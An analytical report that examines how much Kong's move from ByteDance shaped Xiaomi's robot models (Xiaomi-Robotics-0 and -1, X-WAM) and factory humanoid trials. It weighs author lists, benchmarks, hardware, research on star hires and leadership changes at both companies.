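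Author lists give limited support to the reports that Kong brought "quite a few" former ByteDance colleagues with him. Two or three people from his earlier papers seem to have worked at Xiaomi by July 2026, and only one of them is listed in the *GR-3 Technical Report*. None of the six people whom that report credits with model architecture or training appears on a Xiaomi paper. Others may have moved to jobs in hardware, data collection or unpublished research, which author lists would not show. Matching names also misses anyone who publishes under a different name.

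There was more continuity within Xiaomi. The February paper has 23 authors, and 12 of them are also on the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 paper, seven as core contributors. The July model seems to have come from the existing team, joined by 21 new authors, two of whom had appeared on Kong's papers.

Kong's name is on none of the three papers. U0 lists five senior leads separately, and he is not among them. Guo and colleagues thank another 21 people by name in the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 paper, but not him. This is a change from ByteDance, where he was an author of every GR paper. It may not mean much, though, because the August reports named Chen Long as head of a VLA team at Xiaomi, and no Long Chen is among the authors either. Either Chen's team worked on something else or Xiaomi does not put every team leader on its papers.

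### Which methods moved

GR-3 and the two Xiaomi models that control robots have the same basic layout. Each joins a vision-language model to a network called a diffusion transformer, which generates actions using flow matching.

| | GR-3 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 billion | 4.7 billion | 2.6, 5.1 or 10.5 billion |
| Architecture | Qwen2.5-VL and a diffusion transformer with half as many layers | Qwen3-VL and a 16-layer diffusion transformer | Qwen3-VL and a diffusion transformer with as many layers, but narrower |
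| Company's own recordings | 286 hours by teleoperation, half an hour of people's hands | 738 hours by teleoperation | over 100,000 hours with UMI devices, over 7,200 hours with robots |
| Other data | Images and text from the web | Public robot data, over 80 million image-and-text samples | Public robot data, images and text |
| Training | Robot and web data mixed, separate models for different tasks | Pre-training on all data, then post-training for one robot | Pre-training on automatically labelled UMI recordings, then post-training on robots and instructions |
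| Tests | Three real tasks against π0 | Three simulated benchmarks, two real tasks against π0.5 | Four simulated benchmarks, unseen rooms, four new real tasks against π0.5 |

Most of what the three models share was common in the field by 2026, and π0 had the same layout before GR-3 did. Cai and colleagues list π0, π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1 and GR-3 together as models that use flow matching, and credit several groups with the idea of adding image-and-text data. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, places the earlier models from Kong's team, GR-1 and GR-2, in a family of models from many laboratories that predict future images along with movements.

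A few narrower choices match. In both GR-3 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the diffusion transformer draws only on the later layers of the vision-language model, which saves computing time. Both also let each movement in a chunk use information only from earlier movements, and both generate a chunk in five steps. But ByteDance had published all these choices, and Cai and colleagues cite the GR-3 report, so the matches are weak evidence of influence by Kong's team. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, whose paper has more of Kong's former co-authors, is less like GR-3 in the first respect, because it went back to a diffusion transformer with as many layers as the vision-language model.

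Xiaomi's descriptions do not include GR-3's more distinctive features. ByteDance had trained GR-3 to recognise impossible instructions and had added extra normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a stable range. In ByteDance's own tests, GR-3 followed instructions much less well without those layers. If a group from ByteDance had brought its methods to Xiaomi, one would expect it to have kept these features.

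The main contribution of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 came from elsewhere and concerns asynchronous execution, which keeps the robot moving while the model computes. The model plans movements in one-second chunks, each of which takes 80 milliseconds to compute on a consumer graphics card. In 2025, Physical Intelligence had developed the method of feeding already planned movements into the model to keep the motion smooth. Xiaomi's team found that this let the model take a shortcut in training. Because successive movements tend to be similar, it could do well by copying the ones it had received, without making much use of the camera images.

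To fix this, Cai and colleagues let only the first new movements in a chunk draw on the old ones, so the later movements had to rely on the images and the instruction. In a towel-folding test, the version without this change often got stuck when it picked up two layers of cloth, flinging the towel again and again. With the change, the robot folded 1.2 towels a minute, compared with about 1 for the other versions and for π0.5. In a second test, the new version was the fastest at taking apart Lego structures and sorting the bricks, but the two methods that paused to compute made slightly fewer mistakes.

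Xiaomi's February team built a strong VLA model without much visible help from ByteDance, as hardly any of Kong's former co-authors were on the paper. On CALVIN, the simulated desk that Kong's team had used for years, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 completed an average of 4.80 tasks out of five, compared with 4.64 for GR-2 and 4.49 for RoboVLMs. On a desk it had not trained on, it averaged 4.75, against 4.25 for RoboVLMs. GR-2 and RoboVLMs were one to two years older, so the scores are weak evidence of which team was better.

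The best argument for continuity is that Kong's team had used recordings of people to make up for scarce robot data from GR-1 onwards, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 applies the same idea on a far larger scale with UMI grippers. However, other researchers had introduced the gripper in 2024, and Guo and colleagues cite several groups that were already collecting data with such devices, including the American company Generalist. Kong would have had good reasons to favour this strategy, but by 2026 Xiaomi could have got the idea from others.

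A less well-known project, X-WAM, is closer to GR-1. Both predict future video and robot movements together, and X-WAM also predicts the distance of objects from the camera. *Unified 4D World Action Modeling from Video Priors with Asynchronous Denoising* (2026) presents X-WAM as joint work by Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua and two other institutions. Its ten authors include Xinghang Li, Peiyan Li and Huaping Liu. X-WAM reached a success rate of 79.2 per cent on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 later scored 74.5 per cent. Guo and colleagues present this as the best result so far, but their table omits X-WAM. The two teams may have trained on different data, so the scores may not be comparable. On RoboDojo, a newer and broader benchmark, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 20.07 and X-WAM 7.69.

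### What Xiaomi-Robotics-1 achieved

Any difference Kong's arrival made should be easiest to see in Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Its central claim is that a robot model improves predictably as it learns from more recordings. Guo and colleagues tested this by pre-training copies of the 5-billion-parameter version on different shares of about 20,000 hours of UMI data, then giving each copy the same post-training. They tested the copies in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects, on four tasks that were all in the post-training data: putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa.

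Without pre-training on movements, the robot succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts. About 2,500 hours of recordings raised that to 53 per cent, 10,000 hours to 69 per cent and 20,000 hours to 75 per cent. The effect was largest for shoes, where the success rate went from zero to 75 per cent. Larger models also did better, with overall rates of 61, 75 and 79 per cent for the three sizes.

This is good evidence that the recordings helped, with the first 2,500 hours making the biggest difference. It is weaker evidence for the value of the full 100,000 hours in the paper's title, because the team lacked the computing budget to run these comparisons on more than a fifth of the data. The gains were already shrinking by then, so the full collection may not reach the success rate of almost 90 per cent that another six points per doubling would give.

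The tests also seem to have involved few attempts. The success rates for shoes with the three model sizes were 58, 75 and 92 per cent, which match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts (a multiple of 12 would also fit). With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference between one size and the next, though probably not the overall rise from 26 to 75 per cent.

A separate test measured how quickly the model could learn four jobs that were not in Xiaomi's robot recordings: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer and packing a box. Each model attempted each job ten times. With 36 hours of new recordings in total, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts (75 per cent) and π0.5 in 16 (40 per cent). The gap was widest for the printer, where the robot has to handle loose sheets of paper. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded at that job seven times out of ten and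 the best rival twice.

Xiaomi ran all of these tests itself on its own robots, as ByteDance had done for GR-3. RoboCasa365, a larger successor to RoboCasa, is a public benchmark, which makes comparison easier. Some of its 50 test tasks need a single skill, and others need a combination of skills that may or may not have appeared in the model's training data. The table shows success rates for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and three of the nine models that Guo and colleagues compared it with.

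| Model | All tasks | Single skills | Practised combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 35.9% | 68.6% | 20.1% | 14.9% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 46.6% | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.4% | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives the average as 57.6 per cent, but the results for the three groups of tasks work out at 57.4.) On single skills, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was barely ahead of ABot-M0.6, the previous leader. Its advantage came from combining skills, especially in new combinations, where it succeeded more than twice as often as any other model in the comparison. Household robots need this ability most, but Xiaomi-Robotics-1 still failed at new combinations two times out of three.

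RoboDojo scores give an idea of how much Xiaomi improved in five months. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 6.93, about a third of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's 20.07. These scores include credit for partly finished tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 fully completed only 13.9 per cent of the tasks, which was still the best result in the comparison.

### The apartment trial

In November 2026 Xiaomi announced that it had begun a "trial operation" of the model in its Youth Apartments. According to ifeng's technology desk in *小米机器人最新进展公布* (2026), a robot worked for more than 30 minutes without a break and completed more than 50 tasks in sequence across three rooms. It fetched its tools, tidied a table, cleared away rubbish, put things back and finally checked the whole flat again. The longest run in the July paper was a suitcase-packing job of just over ten minutes.

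This is the only model result that Xiaomi published after Kong reportedly took over the larger department in August, so going by dates, it is the one most likely to be his. It also has the least evidence behind it. Xiaomi did not say how many attempts it made, how many failed, or whether anyone helped the robot, so the public cannot tell whether the 30-minute run was typical or the best of many. Xiaomi also did not say whether it had trained the robot in that apartment beforehand. If it had, the trial would be very different from the tests in unseen rooms.

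A robot that succeeds at 98 per cent of tasks and cannot correct its mistakes will complete 50 in a row only about 36 per cent of the time. At the 75 per cent success rate from the July tests, it would almost never do so. The tasks in the apartment must have been easier than tidying a whole sofa, or the robot must have been able to notice mistakes and try again. Both are likely, because 50 tasks in 30 minutes leaves 36 seconds for each, and the final check of the apartment would have let the robot fix what it had missed.

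The robot also relied on an agent system that Xiaomi had built on top of the pre-trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model, Jiemian News (2026) reported in *小米披露机器人业务两项最新落地进展*. Such a system typically plans the robot's next steps, while the VLA model controls its movements. That planning may have mattered as much as the model to the robot's success in the apartment, and Xiaomi has not separated their contributions.

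### How much of this can be credited to Kong

The evidence for Kong's influence varies by release and is weakest for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which has no reliable overlap in authors and whose main technique builds on Physical Intelligence's work. Xiaomi also reportedly had a VLA team that did not answer to him at the time. He reportedly spent his first weeks having long conversations to find out where the team stood, so he was probably not yet redesigning its model.

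The July releases are better candidates. Kong had been at Xiaomi for about a year by then, the scale had changed, and some of his former co-authors were working on both releases. But no known source identifies which releases he directed. The connection through U0's project lead may have started at Tsinghua, and half of the February team stayed on to build Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

A good research leader may also change a company in ways that don't appear in any paper, such as by persuading it to pay for 100,000 hours of recordings or by stopping unpromising projects. Kong could have done either without writing code or being listed as an author. This is the most plausible form of the claim but also the hardest to check, because the public record would look the same if Xiang Diyun or someone else had made those decisions.

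Nobody can observe what Xiaomi would have done without Kong. The closest comparison is with other companies, many of which published robot models at about the same time, including Alibaba's Qwen team, which released Qwen-RobotManip in 2026. By then a newcomer could start from an open vision-language model and Physical Intelligence's public code, neither of which existed when Kong began at ByteDance. A company with Xiaomi's resources would probably have published some VLA model in 2026 with or without him, but it is much less certain that it would have reached the top of RoboCasa365 by July.

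The most useful missing fact is when Xiaomi began collecting its UMI recordings. It could feasibly have started after Kong arrived, since about 70 people recording for five hours every day would have gathered 100,000 hours between September 2025 and June 2026. If so, he may well have been responsible for the decision that mattered most for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. If the collection was already under way in the spring of 2025, someone else made that decision while Kong was still at ByteDance.

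## The case that factories, hardware and money matter more than one hire

Xiaomi had been building robots for four years before Kong reportedly arrived. It also had a car factory to test them in, a research budget averaging more than 20 billion yuan a year, and a robotics division whose current head, Xiang Diyun, has worked at the company since 2012, according to The Wire China. On this reading, Kong joined a project already well under way, and another capable research leader would have got much the same results.

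The argument requires that Xiaomi could not have reached its 2026 results without the factory and the hardware, but could have come close without Kong, even if he contributed something. The factory trials support the first claim well. The second is harder to test, and research on what happens when star employees change jobs helps only partly.

### Robots, hands and money

Xiaomi set up its robotics laboratory in 2021, the year it showed CyberDog, a four-legged robot meant mainly for developers. *Xiaomi ci riesce*, from the Italian trade site Innovation Post, describes the robots that followed. CyberOne, in August 2022, was 177 centimetres tall, weighed 52 kilograms and had 21 degrees of freedom, meaning its joints could move in 21 independent ways. It mostly showed that Xiaomi could build a robot that walked on two legs. The smaller CyberDog 2 followed in 2023.

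The humanoid that Xiaomi presented in August 2026 is 170 centimetres tall, weighs 66 kilograms and has 66 degrees of freedom, half of them in the hands. Its engineers designed it around factory work, matching its height to that of an average worker. ITBear reported that its joints let it reach more than 80 per cent of the space in which the car factory's workers do their jobs. It is still a prototype, with no price or sale date.

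Xiang said in August that two humanoids were working in the factory. One was the new model. Unwire.hk reported that the other was a robot Xiaomi had developed in 2023 and 2024, when Kong was still at ByteDance working on GR-1 and GR-2. This is the clearest evidence that the factory project did not start with him.

Xiaomi also hired for hardware, recruiting Lu Zeyu in late 2025 to lead its work on robot hands, according to TMTPost's *Xiaomi Taps Tesla's Former Dexterous Hand Expert for Robotics Push*. Lu had worked on touch sensors, grasping and hand structure for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Unlike Kong, Lu announced the move publicly.

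A redesigned hand followed in March 2026. According to *Xiaomi sad ima humanoidnog industrijskog robota koji se znoji*, a report in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, it took up 60 per cent less space than the old one, which brought it down to human size, and had 83 per cent more powered degrees of freedom. Sensors covered about 8,200 square millimetres of the palm and fingers, so the robot could feel objects its cameras could not see. Xiaomi expected the hand to survive more than 150,000 grasps, compared with a usual figure of about 10,000. The engineers ran liquid through printed metal channels to cool the hand's small, tightly packed motors, which get hot during long work.

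A factory robot needs all of this, and a robot foundation model doesn't supply it. A hand that wears out after 10,000 grasps would last less than a month if it worked around the clock at the pace of Xiaomi's line, making one grasp every 76 seconds. However, Lu is unlikely to have designed much of the new hand in about four months. Xiaomi probably already had most of the work in progress.

(The published numbers for the hands are also confusing. Reports gave the earlier hand 22 to 27 degrees of freedom and the August robot 33, and United Daily News treated this as an increase. If 33 is the total for two hands, each has only 16 or 17, which would be a decrease.)

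Xiaomi spent 105.5 billion yuan on research and development from 2021 to 2025 and plans to spend over 200 billion in the next five years, ifeng reported in November. Average yearly spending would rise from about 21 billion yuan to more than 40 billion. The totals cover the whole company, including phones, cars and chips, and Xiaomi has not published a figure for robots.

A rough calculation suggests that robots take a small share of Xiaomi's research spending. If each of the division's reported 200 or so employees cost 2 million yuan a year, including equipment and computing, the division would cost 400 million yuan a year, or about 2 per cent of Xiaomi's average annual research spending in 2021–2025. The 100,000 hours of hand-held recordings behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would have cost 50 million yuan even at a generous 500 yuan an hour. Both unit costs are guesses, but they would have to be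 too low by a factor of ten or more before robots seriously strained Xiaomi's budget.

This weakens the argument from money more than it supports it. Xiaomi could have afforded such a collection years earlier but, as far as outsiders know, did not make one. ByteDance was not short of money either. Xiaomi needed a large budget for what it did in 2026, but that can't explain why it acted then, or why the results came from Xiaomi rather than another rich company. The factory is a more likely explanation, because ByteDance has nothing like it.

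### What a car factory adds

For most robotics start-ups, getting into a working factory is hard. A manufacturer has to open up a workstation, and the start-up's engineers then have to stay on site for months to record data and adjust the machine. Xiaomi doesn't have to negotiate for access. You Yangwei, who leads work on the robots' movement and manipulation, told journalists in July that the team tested robots in the real factory every week. In the same interview, published in Leiphone's *对话小米具身游洋威* (2026) (roughly, "A conversation with Xiaomi's You Yangwei"), You said that turning a performing robot into a working one was hard because it placed high demands on the whole system of hardware and software, not only on algorithms or models.

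Xiaomi's factory already had more than 700 conventional robots, according to Innovation Post, so the humanoids get the jobs those robots cannot do. Xiang told interviewers that the company looks for stations that ordinary automation will not be able to take over for another one or two years, typically because the job needs touch, involves soft parts or has a complicated procedure. A separate team that plans automation for Xiaomi's cars, phones and large appliances helps pick the stations, and an outside supplier would rarely see such a plan.

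The factory's software helps too. When the humanoids sort panels, the production system sends them the number of the next panel and its slot in the rack, so they don't have to read a printed list, as Xin Wenhui explains in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (辛, 2026). Xin's article is close to a press release, but this detail is easy to believe. It shows how much of a robot's apparent competence can come from its surroundings, since the robot model has less to work out when the factory supplies this information.

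### March and July: the nut station

Xiaomi held the first public trial in the workshop where it casts large parts of the car body. A robot picked self-tapping nuts from an automatic feeder and loaded them on both sides of a workstation. It worked on its own for three hours and succeeded on both sides at once in 90.2 per cent of cycles, while keeping to the line's fastest pace of one cycle every 76 seconds. Xiaomi reported these figures in a statement, which Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line* summarised.

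Loading a nut is hard for a robot because the nut's grooves make it sit differently in the fingers each time, and a magnet at the station pulls on a positioning pin and shifts the part during the attempt. *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes how Xiaomi dealt with this. The robot combined images from a front camera and a wrist camera with readings from a touch sensor at the fingertips. Reflections can cause camera errors and fingers brushing against each other can cause false touch readings, but combining the two usually showed whether the hand held the nut. A separate controller kept the robot upright, recalculating in less than a millisecond how to satisfy balance first, then safety, then the task. Xiaomi had trained the robot's balance in simulation by randomly pushing thousands of virtual robots.

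Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, wrote in March that the factory work also built on the company's foundation model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, together with reinforcement learning, TechNode reported. So the trial does not cleanly separate the two readings. It is not evidence of Kong's influence either, since the author list of the paper on that model has no reliable overlap with his old team.

In July Xiaomi reported a success rate of 98 per cent at the same station, compared with 99 per cent for its workers. The failure rates were therefore 2 per cent and 1 per cent. At one cycle every 76 seconds, there are about 142 cycles in three hours and about 379 in an eight-hour shift.

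| Success rate per cycle | Failures in three hours | Failures in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% (robot, March) | 14 | 37 |
| 98% (robot, July) | 3 | 8 |
| 99% (workers) | 1.4 | 4 |

In March somebody would have had to deal with a failure about every 13 minutes, and in July about once an hour. That is a large practical improvement, but the robot still failed twice as often as the workers did. (The March figure fits a single three-hour run, since 129 successes in 143 cycles round to 90.2 per cent.)

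The March and July figures seem comparable, because both Xin's article and a TMTPost item from the same day describe 90.2 and 98 per cent as the success rate for work on both sides. If the July figure had counted single nuts instead, and failures on the two sides were independent, 98 per cent would have meant about 96 per cent for a pair (0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604), and the number of failures in three hours would have been nearer six than three.

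Xiaomi calls the workers' figure a pass rate and does not say whether it covers one nut or two. If workers get 99 per cent of single nuts right, they get both right about 98 per cent of the time, and the robot had already caught up in July. If the figure covers both nuts, as the robot's does, the robot was still behind in July.

Kong's effect could also be real but too small to measure. Xiaomi published no cycle time, running time or number of parts for July, as Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* pointed out. If the 98 per cent came from another three-hour run, with three failures in 142 cycles, the true failure rate could be between about 0.4 and 6 per cent. That would show that the robot improved after March, but not how it compares with a person. The missing cycle time matters too, because a robot that is allowed two minutes per car has an easier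 job than one that must finish in 76 seconds.

Xiaomi gave its robots two more jobs in July: sorting the soft panels that cover the sides of the car's centre console, and folding empty parts boxes. The robots succeeded at each 90 per cent of the time. When a panel jammed going into the rack, the robot detected the resistance and tried again at a slightly different angle. When it had to lean into the box for a panel at the far side, it steadied itself with one hand on the edge.

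Xiaomi has not said how much of the rise from 90 to 98 per cent came from the model, the hand or adjustments at the station. Weekly tests in the factory have the most direct support as an explanation, because You said the need for reliability was why the team had kept working on that one station.

### November: eight hours on the line

On 3 November Xiaomi published a video of humanoids sorting console panels for a full shift in the final assembly workshop. Mobile robots brought boxes of randomly placed panels, and two humanoids moved the panels to a rack in the order the cars would come down the line. Xiaomi said the humanoids met the station's needs for the whole day.

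The counter in the video ended at 8 hours and 5 minutes. The robots stopped twice to charge, after 3 hours 2 minutes and 6 hours 3 minutes of work. In the second half of the shift, one of them dropped a panel on the floor, as the Russian news site The Insider noted, and a third robot with a human-like upper body on wheels picked it up. Xiaomi did not say how long the charging took or whether both humanoids stopped at once, so viewers cannot tell how long the station stood still.

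The stops suggest that one charge lasts about three hours. The March trial also lasted three hours, which may have been as long as the robot could run on one charge. If so, charging and scheduling partly explain the longer shift in November, and the headline number is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

Xiaomi left out most of what a factory manager would want to know. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) lists among the omissions the number of panels, the success rate over the shift and whether people had to help. On the last point, QbitAI's Chinese report *人形机器人开始拼真活* (2026) (roughly, "Humanoid robots start competing on real work") says that safety staff stood by and never had to step in. It gives no source and is full of praise for Xiaomi, so it is weak evidence.

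The success rate is the most serious gap. Xiaomi has published the 76-second cycle only for the nut station, but if the panel station had to match that pace and each car needed at least one panel, the robots would have handled about 380 panels in eight hours. At July's success rate of 90 per cent, about 38 would have gone wrong. The video shows only one dropped panel. The robots may have improved a lot since July or corrected most of their mistakes themselves, or Xiaomi may have left the rest out of the six-minute video.

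Even so, the November trial is the best evidence for the view that factories matter more than one hire. A team without a production line could have trained the model, but would have struggled to test it for a whole shift with real parts, mobile robots and a production system that set the order of the work.

Owning the factory does not seem to be essential, however. The American company Figure tested its robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, and the Chinese company AgiBot tested its own at a factory in Nanchang where Longcheer makes tablets. Both got access by signing a partner. Clubic reports that an AgiBot robot ran for 64 hours on a tablet line with a success rate of 99.99 per cent, far better than anything Xiaomi has published. Clubic adds that the line had been set up for the demonstration, and handling tablets may be much easier than handling soft panels. Ownership is still a real advantage,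 though not a decisive one, because an owner gets in sooner and can stay longer.

### What still holds the robots back

In August Xiang expected the nut station to reach 99 per cent by the end of 2026. Xiang estimated that complex jobs that now take a worker 30 to 50 steps would need another two to three years.

Errors add up over a long job, as in the apartment trial. A robot that cannot correct its mistakes would have to get 99.98 per cent of steps right, failing about once in 5,000, to finish a 50-step job as reliably as a worker loads nuts. Few robots will ever be that accurate on soft or irregular parts, so progress on long jobs will probably depend on robots that notice their errors and recover, as the panel-sorting robots did when a panel jammed.

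Speed is another problem. Xiang said that the robots come close to human efficiency on tasks of three to five seconds but lose a good deal on tasks of more than a minute. (ITBear's wording could mean that efficiency falls by more than 30 per cent or that it falls to a little over 30 per cent of a worker's. The second would be much worse.)

Xiang attributed the slow progress from 98 to 99 per cent to the learned model that controls the robot. Engineers cannot look inside the model to find out why it failed in a rare situation, so they cannot simply fix the fault as they would in ordinary software. Webull, a trading platform, carries a machine-translated summary of the same round of interviews, in which one of Xiaomi's two managers says the bottleneck for household robots today "is really AI". The translation is poor and does not make clear whether Xiang or You was speaking, but the remark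 fits what Xiang said about the nut station.

These comments, from people with no obvious reason to flatter Kong, count against the view that hardware and factories matter most. Lei's defence of using humanoids does too. When users asked in November whether a factory needs them, Lei answered that the same hardware can adapt to many jobs without changes. That is true only if the software can learn each new job, which is the purpose of a foundation model. Building one body for every task therefore makes a company more dependent on the model and on whoever leads the work on it.

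The two readings therefore seem to apply to different periods. Hardware, the factory and patient engineering explain most of how Xiaomi got a robot to 98 per cent on one short task. Getting many long tasks right without years of adjustment for each is harder, and that job falls mainly to the model team. If Kong makes a large difference, it should show in that work, and Xiaomi expects those results in 2028 or 2029.

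### Do good people take their performance with them?

Research on job moves gives some idea of what to expect from a hire like this one. The best-known study, *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), compared Wall Street stock analysts who changed banks with those who stayed. The magazine *Institutional Investor* had ranked all of them among the best in their field between 1988 and 1996. Analysts who moved did worse straight away, and the effect lasted at least five years.

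An earlier article from the same project, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* by Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), covered 1,052 star analysts at 78 banks. In the year after a move, 46 per cent did poorly, and performance fell by about 20 per cent on average. When a bank announced such a hire, its share price also fell, by 0.74 per cent on average.

Results in the 2008 study varied widely around the average. Performance fell most for analysts who went to a weaker bank or moved alone. Those who moved between banks of similar quality recovered after about two years. Analysts who went to a stronger bank, or who brought colleagues along, had no significant decline. The study concluded that much of what looks like individual talent depends on the employer and on close colleagues.

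Kong's case is hard to place in this scheme because Xiaomi was stronger than ByteDance in hardware and manufacturing but had published far less on robot models. He reportedly brought colleagues, which should have helped, although only two or three of them appear in author lists at Xiaomi. The finding about colleagues also needs some caution, because banks probably hired whole teams only when those teams were unusually good. The teams may have succeeded as much because they were good as because they moved together.

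Groysberg and Lee (2009), in *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, looked at why banks hired the analysts. Performance dipped briefly among those hired to strengthen the bank's existing work, while those hired to start something new did worse for much longer. Xiaomi had almost no public record in robot foundation models before 2026, so Kong's job looks more like starting something new. If the same pattern holds, his progress would be slow and difficult at first.

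*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) points the other way. It examined patents by engineers who left American companies for foreign ones, to see when the new employer gained knowledge from the old one. The new employer learned more when the engineers' expertise was far from its own, when they worked outside its core technology, and when it was less tied to its established methods. These findings suggest that Kong would be a valuable hire for a company that knew more about hardware than robot models.

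The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The bank studies measured whether people still did well after moving, and the patent study measured whether the new employer learned something. A researcher can have a frustrating first year and still teach a company a great deal. The patent study is more relevant to what Kong did for Xiaomi, but its measure would not work well here. It treats citations of earlier patents as signs of learning, and Xiaomi could cite GR-3 without hiring anyone who had worked on it.

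There is little research on AI researchers who move from one company to another. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) compares the citations of researchers who left universities for industry, before and after the move, with those of researchers who stayed. The movers' citations rose at first, but the gain faded the longer they spent in industry. A company's computing power and data may explain the early rise, and its secrecy may explain the later fall. Kong was already at a company, so he probably gained less computing power by moving, but he is absent from all of Xiaomi's papers, which fits the secrecy explanation fairly well.

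A bank analyst writes reports under their own name with a few assistants, and clients vote on the work every year, whereas a robot model needs dozens of people, thousands of hours of recordings and working machines. If even analysts do worse after leaving their colleagues, the decline should be larger for the head of a robotics team. But a robotics researcher can keep using public models, papers and code after changing jobs, while analysts in the 1990s could not take as many of their old employer's tools with them. Analysts' rankings also depend partly on their bank's reputation, which would exaggerate the loss when they move to a less prestigious bank.

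Together, the studies make it unlikely that Kong could have turned Xiaomi around by himself in a few months. They are consistent with him having a large effect over several years, particularly if he could rebuild a team around him.

### The departure of Chen Long

Building that team brought a setback. The department that Kong reportedly took over in August 2026 absorbed the VLA team under Chen Long. In September a WeChat account called SeeMotion (看身手) reported that Chen was leaving to found a company with Xu Zhuo, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and that a leading venture capital firm had already invested. Most readers will know the story from the version Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished, *雷军招来的90后AI天才，又一位将离开小米* (2026), whose title translates roughly as "Another of the young AI talents Lei Jun recruited is about to leave Xiaomi".

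Chen had come to Xiaomi in March 2025 from Wayve, a British self-driving company, and worked mainly on cars. The car division's driver-assistance group had assigned Chen's team to explore VLA models. Chen's team worked with Xiaomi's language model team to build MiMo-Embodied, which learned from driving and robot data together. Xiaomi released it in November 2025 and put an extended version in its cars in March 2026. This background probably explains why Chen isn't named on the three Xiaomi robot papers, and makes Chen's team a less likely source of the February model than its name suggests.

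It also shows how much robot expertise Xiaomi had outside Kong's group. The Xiaomi-Robotics-1 paper by Guo and colleagues lists Hangjun Ye as an author. That is also the name of the executive who built up Xiaomi's self-driving team and had been at the company for almost 15 years by late 2025. If this is the same person, the car division contributed to the robot model as well.

According to the article, Chen's departure followed naturally from the reorganisation, in which Chen went from running a team to being put into someone else's. This is the writer's interpretation. The article quotes neither Chen nor anyone close to Chen on the reasons, and in an April interview Chen had spoken warmly of the freedom Xiaomi's managers allowed.

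There are good reasons to doubt that the reorganisation was the whole cause. Only about six weeks passed between the first reports of the new department and the article, a short time to find a co-founder and raise money, so Chen may have been planning the company before August. Wang Naiyan, who led Xiaomi's more advanced self-driving work, also left that month to start a robotics company, and no report connects that departure with Kong. (The summary at the top of the Huxiu page puts Wang's exit in September 2025, but the article makes clear that Wang's last day was 7 September 2026.) Investors were eager to fund robotics start-ups in 2026, and that alone could have drawn both Chen and Wang away.

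But the timing also fits the possibility that the new structure pushed out someone who was already undecided. Losing control of a team is a common reason to leave, and Chen had a strong reputation and somewhere to go. The reorganisation was probably one cause of the departure, though perhaps not the only one.

Xiaomi's gains from the new department are even harder to identify. The eight-hour shift and the apartment trial came three months after Kong took over, too soon for the change of structure to have contributed much to either. Nobody has reported how many of Chen's colleagues stayed. If most did, Xiaomi lost one leader but kept the people who did the detailed work, and the argument that one hire matters little applies equally to one departure. Chen's departure may still hurt Xiaomi by creating a competitor. An investor told SeeMotion that Chen's company will begin with flexible manufacturing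 and the sorting of goods, which is close to the work that Xiaomi's own humanoids were doing in November.

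## What ByteDance lost and how it responded

ByteDance had gone through something similar a year before Xiaomi did. It reorganised its robotics work in April 2025, and Kong, who had started that work, left about two months later. One interpretation is that ByteDance lost its robotics founder and part of his team and then spent a year without a proper successor, which fits the year after Kong left. Another is that it rebuilt the team and committed more to robotics than before. This view is based mostly on decisions ByteDance has made since the spring of 2026, and it has published few results from them.

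### A new chain of command

Kong's team belonged to AI Lab, which ByteDance founded in 2016 as its main centre for AI research. TAIBO's *Li Hang, the head of ByteAI Lab, has officially stepped down* (2025) traces the lab's decline. Its first head, Ma Weiying, reported directly to ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming. Li Hang took over in mid-2020. From 2023 ByteDance moved the lab's language model and video groups into Seed, and from 2024 Li reported to Seed's head, Zhu Wenjia. In April 2025 ByteDance moved more of the lab's groups into Seed, including robotics.

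By then Seed had a second leader, Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of Google DeepMind. He had arrived in February to run basic research and reported to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. Several technical leaders began reporting to Wu instead of Zhu, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025). Li Hang did too, so Kong's team still reported to him but now came under Wu.

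Reports differ on what happened to Li next. On 16 June 2025, TAIBO reported that Li was stepping down and that the staff system now listed Li as "labor/consultant". Ten days later, AI Technology Review reported that Li had this label because Li had retired and returned under a new contract, still managing the same teams. The second account is more likely, because both of ByteDance's main robotics papers from the following winter list Li as a supervisor.

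ByteDance therefore kept some continuity in the team's leadership. The robotics team had become a formal unit in July 2023 under Li's direct leadership, according to United Daily News's *月薪最高逾50萬！字節跳動布局人形機器人* (2025), an article on ByteDance's hiring. Kong had started the work and the press called him its head, but Li had also run it.

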